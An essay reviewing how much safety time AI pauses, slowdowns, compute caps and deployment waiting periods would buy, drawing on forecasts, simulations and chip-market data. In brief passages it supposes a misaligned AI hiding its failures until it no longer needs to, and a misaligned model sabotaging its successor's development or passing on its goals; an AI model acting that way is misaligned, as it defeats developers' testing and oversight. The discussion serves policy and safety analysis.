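However, the advocate of a long pause wanted more than to avoid catastrophe. The goal was a future close to the best possible one, which would also require people to work out how to treat AI systems that might be conscious and how to stop AI from manipulating human beliefs. Keeping AI under control may require solving fewer problems, and one discovery may help with several of them. Some safeguards can also back each other up. If any one of four independent safeguards is enough to prevent a catastrophe, and each works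 with probability 0.5, the chance of avoiding it is already 94 per cent, and returns then diminish very quickly.

The second reason was that people might use a long pause to enhance human intelligence, so that each new generation solved problems faster. This matters only for pauses long enough for those generations to grow up.

The third was that humanity might at some point become wise enough, or good enough at cooperating, to make sensible decisions about AI. The last bit of progress before that point would then be extremely valuable. But nobody knows whether it would come after one year or after thirty, so each month has some chance of being the decisive one, and the expected gain is spread across all of them. The other participant similarly objected that great uncertainty about how hard the problems are makes it hard to justify believing that short pauses do very little.

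### A year or two, or many years

The current debate about how long to slow down is mostly about how fast risk would fall. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk because of what researchers can learn from current models, which he calls an "almost endless gold mine of insight". In his second essay, he adds that the right choices could make the risks "very small", but he doesn't say how long that would take.

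The AI Futures Project thinks it would take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence. Lifland writes that the group doesn't expect anyone to do this within a year or two, even with AI speeding up the research. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo said in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that the work would probably take more than a year, and that even a decade might not be enough for human researchers alone. He thought a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, might manage it in a few years.

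Kokotajlo's main reason is that a misaligned AI might hide its failures until it no longer needed to, so developers couldn't simply test for and fix them. He also expects developers to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart training with a different design. Each stop might be short, but they would add up to a long delay. Safer methods of training and running models may also be slower.

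*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scenario in which a US–Chinese agreement postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Amodei for asserting without argument that careful work and moderate caution will be enough. Mowshowitz concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. They disagree about whether that will remain true of much more capable ones.

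Both positions are compatible with diminishing returns. The table below applies the rates in Gan's main scenario to pauses of different lengths at the start of takeoff. The freed chips go to safety research, and there is no catch-up afterwards. In the last column, safety research is a quarter as productive, but the full-speed risk is still 75 per cent.

| Length of pause | Chance of catastrophe, Gan's estimate of productivity | Chance of catastrophe, a quarter of that productivity |
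|---|---:|---:|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 6 months | 37% | 65% |
| 1 year | 15% | 56% |
| 2 years | 3% | 39% |
| 4 years | 1% | 18% |

With the higher productivity, Amodei's year or two greatly reduces the risk. With the lower one, two years still helps a lot, but even after four years the risk is not very small. No experiment has yet shown which column is more accurate. The last 1 per cent in the middle column comes almost entirely from keeping existing models in use during the pause, so a longer pause at the same stage would hardly reduce it.

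Estimates from the AI Futures Project also suggest that the first year of delay would do the most good. Lifland and colleagues think domestic regulation could cut the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent, and this would come with roughly a year of delay. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if governments carry out the ten-year plan. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the first year removes about 35 percentage points of risk and the next nine years remove about 25, though the two may cover different catastrophes and so may not be directly comparable.

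The remaining risk is large enough to justify those nine years if governments can get them. A smaller benefit per month can still be worth having when the danger is human extinction. Diminishing returns matter only for deciding which months to secure first.

Even if a long delay is needed, most of it can come late. In *AI 2040*, AI improves slowly until it matches top human experts in the mid-2030s, and only then do the countries pause development to work on alignment. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, but his reasons are to gain time for negotiations and to show China that the United States is serious. An agreement may not last that long, and Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if it collapsed, the chips built in the meantime would make takeoff much faster.

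### Stopping once or going slowly throughout

A six-month pause and a year at half speed both delay AI by six months. But the pause gives researchers six more months with one model, while the slowdown gives them twice as long with each new model.

Suppose that six models would normally spend a month each at the frontier, and that each month of study removes half of a model's remaining flaws. At full speed, half of the flaws are left. A six-month pause on one model removes nearly all of its flaws but doesn't help with the other five, so 42 per cent of all flaws are left. Going at half speed throughout also adds six months but leaves only 25 per cent, because the first extra month with a model removes more flaws than the sixth.

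The pause does better if just over half of the total danger comes from a single model and developers pause on that one, but they would have to know which one it was. The example also assumes that studying one model does nothing to fix the next. If many of the fixes carry over, an early pause becomes more useful because it improves all later models.

A participant in another online discussion preferred slowing down to pausing for the same total delay, because researchers could then work on alignment problems as they arose. The participant also thought that pausing shortly after the release of GPT-4 would have gained almost nothing. If a pause comes too early, researchers spend the whole delay with a model they can't learn much from, whereas slowing down eventually gives them a better one.

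This participant also preferred an international pause in two years to one now, guessing that a pause could be ten times as useful once AI could help with the work. The reply was that there could be more than one pause. Researchers might use the first to make AI better at philosophy and long-term strategy, which are hard to train because feedback is slow and unreliable. AI would then be more helpful during the second pause.

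A forum post from 2026 proposes a compromise between pausing and steady pacing. Its author, who isn't sure a slowdown is desirable, wants any slowdown to be strongest in the "critical window" of capabilities where work to reduce risk does the most good. Regulators would tighten or loosen the restrictions as evidence came in. AI development could then move quickly through capability levels where there is little to learn and slowly through those where models are both useful to study and dangerous.

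Lifland and colleagues find that limiting capability research to a fixed share of compute gains time mostly at relatively low levels of capability, but they would rather have that time late in takeoff. A waiting period does better because it slows progress more at high levels of capability.

Waiting for the critical window before slowing down is risky. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises plans that halt a company only when it can't convince auditors that its next model is safe. It compares them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work less well than expected. Some pacing before the critical window would let regulators find out how much their restrictions slow AI down while there is still time to strengthen them.

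## How much time different restrictions buy before and during takeoff

A complete stop to AI research delays every later milestone by a month for each month it lasts, whenever it comes. Most proposed restrictions only slow research down or take away part of what it needs, so the delay depends on how much research continues and how long the restriction lasts.

If research runs at a fraction $s$ of full speed through a stage that would otherwise last $L$ months, then

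$$\text{delay} = L\left(\frac{1}{s}-1\right)$$

Halving the speed of AI progress adds four years to a four-year run-up to takeoff, but only six months to a six-month takeoff. If none of the delay is lost in either case, slowing down during takeoff allows as much safety work as slowing down beforehand only if a month during takeoff is worth eight months before it. Bostrom's illustrative numbers for the first months after AGI would meet that condition, but the threefold rise that Gan tested would not.

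But the early slowdown has to stay in force for eight years and the late one for a year. If a government can sustain a restriction for only a year, it gets six months of delay no matter when it starts, and starting late is better if later months of delay add more safety.

Some research may continue even under a full stop. Lifland and colleagues suggest enforcing a stop by requiring companies to use all their working chips to serve customers. Staff could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and a company that saw the stop coming could generate training data in advance.

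### How the AI Futures model works

Most estimates of what particular restrictions would achieve come from the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI research. It works as a loop:

1. A company starts with compute, human researchers and AI labour.
2. AI that can code helps the company set up experiments faster, and AI with research taste helps it choose better ones. The company needs compute to run them.
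3. The experiments lead to better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same compute. Each improvement is harder to find than the last.
4. The model multiplies training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms. The result, called effective compute, determines how capable the company's AI is.
5. More capable AI does more of the coding and has better taste, which speeds up the next round of experiments.

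Before the Automated Coder, the main change is AI taking over coding. After that, faster coding helps less and less, because the company doesn't have enough compute to run all the experiments it could write. Further acceleration depends mostly on research taste. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that if taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, even without new chips. Otherwise, takeoff may stall until the company gets more compute. The simulations include both outcomes.

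Many of the model's numbers are educated guesses. The forecasters assume, based partly on interviews with researchers, that ten times as much compute for experiments increases research effort about 2.5 times. They also assume that a hundred times as many human coders would only double it, and that no amount of extra coding labour can raise it more than 15-fold.

Lifland and colleagues also have to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They used to extrapolate METR's *time horizon*, the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Since August 2026, they have had two other methods, based on how much AI speeds up coding and on the growth of AI revenue.

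### Taking away compute

Restricting one input usually slows research less than proportionally, because the other inputs are still there. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

$$\text{labour}^{0.55}\times\text{compute}^{0.45}$$

where labour includes both people and AI. Halving compute leaves progress at 73 per cent of its former speed. Halving the speed means taking away almost four fifths of the compute. A company that lost half its compute could make up for it with 76 per cent more labour, some of which AI could supply.

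A forum post that used a modified version of the AI Futures model found a larger effect. It compared takeoff when a company's research compute is held constant with takeoff when the company has a tenth as much. The cut applied to compute for experiments, AI researchers and training runs. With the cut, takeoff took about six times as long, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8 times. When the cut came two years before the Automated Coder, progress was about five times slower.

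The effect is larger because the cut also shrinks training runs. A company with smaller runs needs better algorithms to reach the same capability, and those are harder to find. If speed falls as a fixed power of compute, the sixfold slowdown corresponds to a power of about 0.78, compared with Tadepalli's 0.45 and the 0.5 that Gan assumes:

| Compute left | Speed, power of 0.45 | Speed, power of 0.5 | Speed, power of 0.78 |
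|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One half | 73% | 71% | 58% |
| One quarter | 54% | 50% | 34% |
| One tenth | 35% | 32% | 17% |

For work that would take a year at full speed, cutting compute to a tenth adds 22 months in the first case and five years in the last.

A *compute cap* limits the share of a company's compute that may go to capabilities research. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, their term for the fast part of takeoff, by a year. In their example company, capabilities research would otherwise use 64 per cent of compute, so the cap cuts its compute by about three quarters. If research speed scales with compute to the power of 0.45, a milestone that is a year away at full speed is delayed by 11 months. With a power of 0.78, the delay is just over two years. This rough check ignores growth in the company's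 total compute, but it suggests that their estimate isn't too high. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and should be used to set up a more durable policy.

Stopping compute from growing has a milder effect than cutting it, and the effect depends much more on timing. One of the forecasters tried this with settings that otherwise put the Automated Coder in 2030 and superintelligence 16 months later. Ending growth at the start of 2027 delayed the Automated Coder to 2039 and stretched the rest of takeoff to well over five years. Ending it at the start of 2029 delayed the Automated Coder by only about a year, to March 2031, and stretched the rest of takeoff to four years.

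Starting the freeze two years earlier therefore adds about eight years before the Automated Coder but only about one year after it. The group now expects AI to automate AI research in 2027, so a freeze today would probably resemble the 2029 case more than the 2027 one.

A forum commenter found a similar pattern for a much harsher measure, a lasting 90 per cent loss of the leading company's compute combined with an attack on the chip supply chain. The commenter estimated that this would delay superintelligence by about 7.5 years if it happened early, but by only six months if it happened when superintelligence was closer.

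### Anthropic's training delay and waiting period

In November 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced two measures that slow the company down in different ways. One postpones pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

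The second measure is an experimental 14-day waiting period for each model that "advances the frontier". Amodei also wants a law that would start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days and let a government agency lengthen it substantially.

Amodei called the six-week postponement of one training run "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's median estimate of the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities was only two or three days, equivalent to AI progress continuing at about 94 per cent of normal speed during the six weeks.

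Both ways of counting matter for safety. Researchers working on AI safety in general gain only a couple of days before more dangerous AI arrives, but the staff who have to protect this particular model get six more weeks before it exists. Those weeks could be valuable if the work has to be finished before training starts.

The simulations give the waiting periods more credit. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI). The table gives their figures in the last column and Lifland's medians in the other two:

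| Waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. The figures are medians of wide distributions, so the real delay could be quite different. Gould and Bostock's similar results come from the same model, so they aren't independent confirmation.

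Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals wouldn't gain the extra year or two he hopes for. In their results, each day of a 14-day wait adds 2.6 days of delay, while each day of a 60-day wait adds about 2.1, so the return seems to fall as the wait gets longer. Even at the 60-day rate, a year's delay would take a wait of nearly six months, and it would probably take longer.

### Why a waiting period does little at first

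During a waiting period, researchers keep using the best model that has already completed its wait. The time this restriction buys depends on how much worse that model is than the newest one.

Suppose AI labour speeds up research in proportion to some measure of model quality. If that quality doubles every year, a model from two months ago is 89 per cent as good as the newest one, and the wait hardly matters. If quality doubles every month, the same wait leaves researchers with a model only a quarter as good:

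| Time for model quality to double | Quality available with a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a nine-month wait |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 months | 97% | 89% | 59% |
| 4 months | 92% | 71% | 21% |
| 1 month | 73% | 25% | 0.2% |

The table exaggerates the effect of long waits. They would also make quality double more slowly, so the older model would be closer to the newest one than the table suggests. This probably explains why each extra day of waiting adds less delay than the one before.

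Even so, the delays accumulate. Researchers who use a slightly weaker model take longer to build the next one, which they then also have to wait for. As a result, the delay grows from one milestone to the next, and a 60-day wait can delay superintelligence by twice as long. With the 14-day wait, roughly half of the delay to TED-AI comes after SAR, even though that part of takeoff is usually short.

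The forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each. The company could use a checkpoint only for safety testing during a waiting period, which would start at ten days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could allow earlier use of one checkpoint, for example to defend against a harmful model.

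Under this rule, the company could keep training the model during the wait. If training had to stop, annawang argues, the company would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate in the meantime. But continued training also means a stronger successor may be almost ready when the wait ends.

### Whether to start a cap or a waiting period early

Lifland and Dean (2026) compare caps with waiting periods in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* and conclude that caps are about as good or slightly better, though they may well change their minds. A cap slows research as soon as it takes effect, while more of a waiting period's benefit comes later. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, but if one turned out to be much easier to introduce, they would push for that one.

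A cap on the chips used for capabilities research is more useful than a waiting period when a government has to act quickly. Moving chips out of that research immediately slows a takeoff that is already under way. A waiting period that applies only to new models takes effect gradually, because researchers can keep using the current ones. A government could make the effect immediate by also withdrawing recent models from research.

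An early cap gains more time than a late one, but much of that time comes while models are still weak. A waiting period avoids much of this timing problem. It slows companies little before takeoff, when models improve slowly, and automatically becomes stronger when progress speeds up. A government can therefore introduce one early without using up much of its companies' lead, and it doesn't need to recognise the start of takeoff. Lifland and colleagues add that people who doubt a fast takeoff have less reason to object, because the rule would hardly slow progress if they were right.

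The waiting period's shorter delay could therefore be worth as much as the cap's longer one. Suppose a 15 per cent cap gains a year, all of it early, and a 60 to 90-day wait gains 3.5 to 5 months, all of them late. If a late month is worth three early ones, the cap adds 12 units of safety work and the wait adds 10.5 to 15. This split is too extreme to be realistic, especially for a cap that starts in 2027, but it shows why the delays can't be compared by length alone.

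The two restrictions also help safety researchers in different ways. A cap frees up chips. In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, cutting capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent of compute lets the share for other research rise from 4 to 11 per cent and the share for customers from 19 to 51. A waiting period frees no chips, but it could give safety researchers better AI than capabilities researchers have if safety research is exempt. Such an exemption may be hard to police. Under annawang's rule, staff could use the newest model only to test it.

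Besides slowing progress, keeping new models out of AI research for a waiting period allows time for tests. It also postpones the danger that a misaligned model helping to build its successor will sabotage the work or pass on its own goals. If the rule doesn't also delay public release, customers could get a model before the company's own researchers do, which would give the public more warning of what AI can do.

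Lifland and colleagues have suggested a nine-month wait, which would have a much larger effect than Anthropic's two weeks. A stricter alternative is a freeze, which bans AI research with any model above a fixed capability level. A waiting period only delays improvements to researchers' tools, but a freeze stops them, so the gap between the newest model and the ones researchers may use keeps growing.

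### Reasons to doubt the simulated delays

Compute and AI labour both speed up research, but nobody knows exactly how much each contributes. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Tadepalli argues that this is too high, because a company whose researchers become more productive has reason to buy them more compute. After adjusting for that, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. If he is right, we can be more confident that compute caps would slow research, but waiting periods may slow it less than the simulations suggest.

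*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further. In its model, better software alone can't set off an explosion in AI capability, and halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon. A milestone two years away would then be four years away. On this model, limiting compute would slow progress substantially even during takeoff, while keeping AI out of research would slow it much less.

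The paper compares models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both families, time horizon rises with training compute in much the same way. This supports the link between compute and capability, but it can't show whether future AI researchers could keep speeding up progress with the chips they already have.

Companies with plenty of AI labour and little compute might also switch to research projects that need more thought and fewer experiments. The AI Futures model leaves this out, so it may overestimate how well a cap would work late in takeoff. It also leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making chips, which could speed up takeoff, and shortages of training data, which could slow it down. Kokotajlo has said he trusts the model's forecasts of takeoff speed less than its forecasts of when takeoff will start.

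Lifland considers the estimate for Anthropic's training delay slightly too low, probably partly because of how the model calculates effective compute. It applies each new algorithm to all the training compute a company has ever used, as if an improvement discovered today also upgraded last year's model. But the company often has to train a new model to benefit, which it can't do while it is postponing the run. The forum study of a tenfold cut in compute changed this part of the model for the same reason.

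The simulated waiting periods apply to every improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Under his proposal, a company could release a series of upgrades, each too small to trigger the wait, and use each one immediately. annawang's rule is meant to prevent this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so that small upgrades eventually add up to a change that requires one. An auditor would still have to decide how large that change must be.

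Safety research can also weaken a cap. Lifland and colleagues simulated a rule that left 5 per cent of compute for capabilities research and 25 per cent for safety. They assumed that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute, which doubles the effective allowance. Depending on which power in the earlier table is right, capabilities research would be 37 to 72 per cent faster than under a true 5 per cent cap.

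A company could also cheat on a waiting period by secretly running its newest model on chips that nobody monitors. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that nearly every restriction on AI research fails if a company has enough unmonitored compute. More subtly, the company could let an outside firm use the model to produce training data and then buy that data.

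Dean and Larsen propose that companies log all their computing work, classify it and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to check. They admit that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think additional safeguards could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to cheat.

If an audit could be wrong by 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent for capabilities research, the most its cap allowed, might be using 21 per cent. Its research would then go 16 to 30 per cent faster than it would at 15 per cent. Under a 5 per cent cap, the same error would more than double the compute used for capabilities research and make the research 43 to 85 per cent faster. Auditors would therefore need to be most accurate when the cap is strictest, which may well be during takeoff.

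## Catch-up after early and late pauses

Companies may make up part of a delay afterwards by using the overhang of chips, ideas and money that built up during it. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman describes two extremes. At one, AI has an underlying path that companies return to as soon as they can, so a pause leaves no delay ($r = 0$). At the other, progress resumes at its old rate and every month of pause remains a month of delay ($r = 1$). Stein-Perlman expects the truth to lie between them but doesn't know where.

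A sudden jump in capability can happen only if the restriction ends abruptly or companies find a way around it. Companies must also be able to turn what they have stored into capability quickly. While the restriction holds, stockpiled chips don't cause a jump, no matter how many there are.

Stein-Perlman suggests asking how good a model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 would have been. If it would have nearly matched GPT-4, most of the progress came from compute, and a paused company could catch up by buying chips. If it would have been much weaker, the company would also need the ideas and experience it missed during the pause.

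### Chips

Factories can keep making chips during a ban on large training runs. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant.

Total capacity is growing at a similar rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the increase at 2.6 times in a year, and the increase in capacity to run AI agents at 4.6 times. If a year-long pause left those rates unchanged, a company could end the pause able to run far more AI researchers, even though its best model had not improved.

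How soon companies can use more compute depends on what they have to build. Epoch AI estimated these times in 2025:

| What the company needs to do | Investment in compute | Time needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
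| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Companies can sometimes build much faster. xAI built its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. But most of the large data centres that open during a one-year pause will already be under way when it begins, so the pause would do little to stop them. A pause of several years could discourage companies from starting new ones.

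A limit on chip production stops chips from piling up, and it can keep supply down after it ends, because chip makers that put off building a factory will still need four or five years to build it. But neither a production limit nor a compute cap removes the chips that already exist. A compute cap moves a company's chips from capabilities research to other uses, and the company can move them back when the cap ends. A developer could also try to rent chips from others, since most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI.

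The AI boom began with an overhang. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay on the state of AI in mid-2026, notes that before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Chip makers could easily adapt the designs and switch more factories to them. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

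By mid-2026, companies had used up much of that reserve. Rents for four-year-old H100 chips were rising, and the essay cites a forecast that AI would use most of the world's memory chip production that year. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

The market loosened in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". A Chinese news report, SpaceX资讯's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026), reports that rents for three Nvidia chips have fallen 9 to 24 per cent since their peaks in October and November. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip-hour to $10–12, and Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older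 chips.

However, the surplus seems to be mainly in small batches of chips. Elon Musk said that prices were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer, while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). Large training runs need tightly connected clusters, so the compute that matters most to a frontier developer is probably still scarce. A ban on such runs would free those clusters and could create a surplus of them, unless customers took up the capacity.

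### Algorithms, data, money and staff

Under a ban on large training runs, researchers can still test better algorithms on small models, and AI agents can do much of the work. Stein-Perlman doubts that companies would find more improvements than usual, because they already search as hard as they can and some improvements only work at large scale. A commenter disagreed, arguing that researchers who expect more chips every year look for ways to use them, while researchers with a fixed number would look for ways to need fewer. Some of those methods would also work on a larger cluster. If the commenter is right, researchers under a compute limit could accumulate better algorithms faster than they normally would.

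Companies can use a better algorithm as soon as they have trained a model with it. Only a restriction on capabilities research stops unused algorithms from accumulating during a pause. Such a restriction is harder to enforce than a ban on very large training runs, because inspectors can detect large runs more easily than small experiments.

Data also builds up during a pause. Customers keep using existing models, which gives companies records of what people asked and which answers helped them. Existing models can also write training data. Companies can use both kinds of data in their first training run after the pause. Withdrawing models from the market would stop the supply of customer records, and barring companies from using AI for capabilities research would stop the supply of model-written data. Even without those measures, companies would lack the data that stronger models would have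 produced.

Whether money builds up during a pause depends on what investors expect. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) argues that new technologies rely on hype to attract money before they make a profit, and that even a temporary ban dispels the hype. Investors would move their money elsewhere, suspecting that the ban might last. This argument has weakened since 2023, because AI companies now earn a lot from the models they already have. A company that used the chips freed by a pause to serve customers could save the extra revenue for a larger training run later. It wouldn't earn that revenue if it had to give the chips to safety researchers.

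Spending has also grown. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Companies could pay for some catch-up from their own income, but investors who had been counting on better models might be reluctant to pay for the rest.

Staff are the hardest input to retain during a pause. A company can keep its researchers for a few months, but during a ban lasting years, some would change careers and students would choose other fields. AI Impacts expects companies to take longer to regain staff than funding. Researchers who stayed would also miss some practice. Stein-Perlman expects a training run to go better if the company did one a tenth of the size a year earlier, and a ban on large runs prevents this learning. That learning should matter less near the automation threshold, when AI does most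 of the research.

### A year's pause that leaves three months of delay

Suppose that half of AI progress comes from hardware and half from algorithms, and that companies stop training new models for 12 months. Hardware keeps growing as usual, while research on algorithms continues at half speed. By the end of the pause, hardware has added the equivalent of 6 months of normal AI progress and algorithms have added 3. If companies can use all of it as soon as the pause ends, they are only 3 months behind where they would have been. The retained share is therefore 3 of the 12 months, or 0.25.

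If the pause ends just as the late stage begins, companies' catch-up shortens the late stage by 9 months. Safety researchers gain 12 early months and lose 9 late ones, so the pause adds to total safety work only if a late month is worth less than $12/9$, or about 1.33, early months. If a late month is worth three early ones, the pause reduces total safety work by the equivalent of 15 early months.

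More generally, let $S$ be the share of normal progress that companies store during the pause, and $u$ the share of that store that they manage to use before the threshold. Then

$$r = 1 - uS$$

and the early pause breaks even when a late month is worth $1/(uS)$ early ones. If companies could use only half of their store in time, 7.5 months of the delay would remain and the break-even ratio would double to 2.67.

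The kind of restriction changes $S$. In every row of this table, companies stop training new models for 12 months and can use their whole store at once:

| What continues during the pause | Progress stored | Delay left | The pause helps if a late month is worth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chips at full speed, algorithms at half speed | 9 months | 3 months | less than 1.33 early months |
| Chips at full speed, no work on algorithms | 6 months | 6 months | less than 2 early months |
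| No new chips, algorithms at half speed | 3 months | 9 months | less than 4 early months |
| Neither | none | 12 months | any amount |

If a late month is worth three early ones, stopping algorithmic research isn't enough to make the pause worthwhile, but stopping chip growth is. This result comes from the even split of progress between hardware and algorithms. If algorithms contributed most of the progress, stopping research on them would matter more.

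The result also depends on when companies catch up. Suppose the same pause ends two years before the late stage, and companies use their store at once, skipping 9 months of the early stage. Safety researchers gain 12 early months and lose 9, a net gain of 3 units however much a late month is worth.

This makes a pause shortly before the late stage riskier than a much earlier one. It also means slow catch-up isn't always better, because if companies can't use the stored chips until new data centres are ready, the lost time may come from the late stage.

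When companies jump ahead quickly in the early stage, they skip several models that safety researchers would have studied, and society has less time to get used to each level of capability. The arithmetic leaves out both effects. If researchers would have learned something from the skipped models that they needed later, the true gain is smaller than 3 units and could be negative.

### How much time is left to catch up in

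Extra chips speed up all the research that follows a pause, so they save the most time when a lot of research remains. Suppose a company stops capabilities research completely for 12 months while its compute grows 2.6-fold. Compute keeps growing at that rate afterwards, and research speed depends only on compute. The table shows how much of the 12-month delay remains at the threshold, using the power of 0.5 that Gan assumes and the power of 0.78 implied by the forum study of a tenfold cut in compute:

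| Work left before the threshold when the pause starts, at normal speed | Delay left, power of 0.5 | Delay left, power of 0.78 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 24 months | 5.3 months | 3.6 months |
| 12 months | 8.1 months | 6.8 months |
| 3 months | 10.9 months | 10.5 months |

A pause two years before the threshold loses more than half of its delay, and a pause three months before it loses about a tenth. Stored algorithms would make the catch-up faster in every row, but a late pause leaves little work to speed up. Even if companies could complete the last three months of work instantly, they would still reach the threshold nine months late.

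The protection ends at the threshold, when AI can do all of the research and may very quickly use up whatever has accumulated. A late pause could therefore delay the threshold by almost a year but superintelligence by much less. Safety researchers would gain months with systems just below the threshold but lose some time with the more dangerous systems above it.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post, illustrates how large this effect might be. Its model adds the logarithms of three quantities: spending on training, computing power per dollar, and capability per unit of computing. Each has a fixed reserve of possible improvement. Takeoff starts when the total reaches a set level, so if developers have used less of one reserve by then, they must have used more of another.

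If a pause mainly slows work on algorithms, takeoff therefore starts with more compute and more unused algorithmic improvements. AIs doing research can make those improvements quickly because they don't have to build anything. There are also more of them, because the larger computer that trained the AI can run more copies of it. In the model, a hundredfold increase in spending allows ten times as many copies, which do about three times as much research.

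The author tripled the rate at which developers use up the spending reserve before takeoff. The author didn't simulate a pause, but argued that pausing algorithmic research would have a similar effect. Tripling the rate raised the top speed of takeoff from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of compute a year, but only from 25.5 to 28 without the extra AI researchers. Most of the increase therefore comes from the assumption about copies, which the author says may be a large overestimate.

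The author spent 33 hours on the post and calls its numbers illustrative. The model also measures only the speed of takeoff, so a pause that gave safety researchers several more years and then made takeoff a little faster would count as harmful.

A commenter disputed the model's assumption that the reserve of spending is fixed. The reserve depends on how many of the world's chips developers have yet to put into their largest training run, and the commenter estimated that it was doubling every couple of years as chip production grew. Spending heavily now would leave the reserve less time to grow, so the model underestimates the benefit of spending early. The same correction makes a pause look worse if chip production continues, because the reserve grows while nobody is training. At today's growth rates, the number of chips available for a jump would double in about nine months.

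A late pause can also fail before it ends. One forum commenter expects governments to act only after AI has taken many jobs, by which time it may be close to automating AI research. If governments limited only the compute in each training run, small algorithmic improvements could soon let developers train a dangerous model within the limit. Another commenter replied that AI could cause mass unemployment long before it could automate research, and that safety researchers might make enough progress in the meantime. The second commenter also thought that the terms of the pause would matter a great deal. A late pause that covers algorithmic research avoids much of the problem with limiting only compute.

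### What happened when other technologies stopped

There are few historical examples of catch-up. AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external, such as a war or a law, stopped progress while an important input kept improving. It found one partial match, the land speed record.

The Second World War stopped progress on the land speed record in 1939. Engineers kept improving engines during the war and developed the jet engine for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years and nearly reached the old trend before progress stalled again. Few people put much money into the record, so somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more.

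In other cases that look similar, the uneven progress came from the technology itself. The performance of fibre-optic cables stalled because engineers had to make three changes at once to produce the next generation, whereas earlier generations had mostly needed one. Performance then returned to its earlier trend. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as physicists invented new designs.

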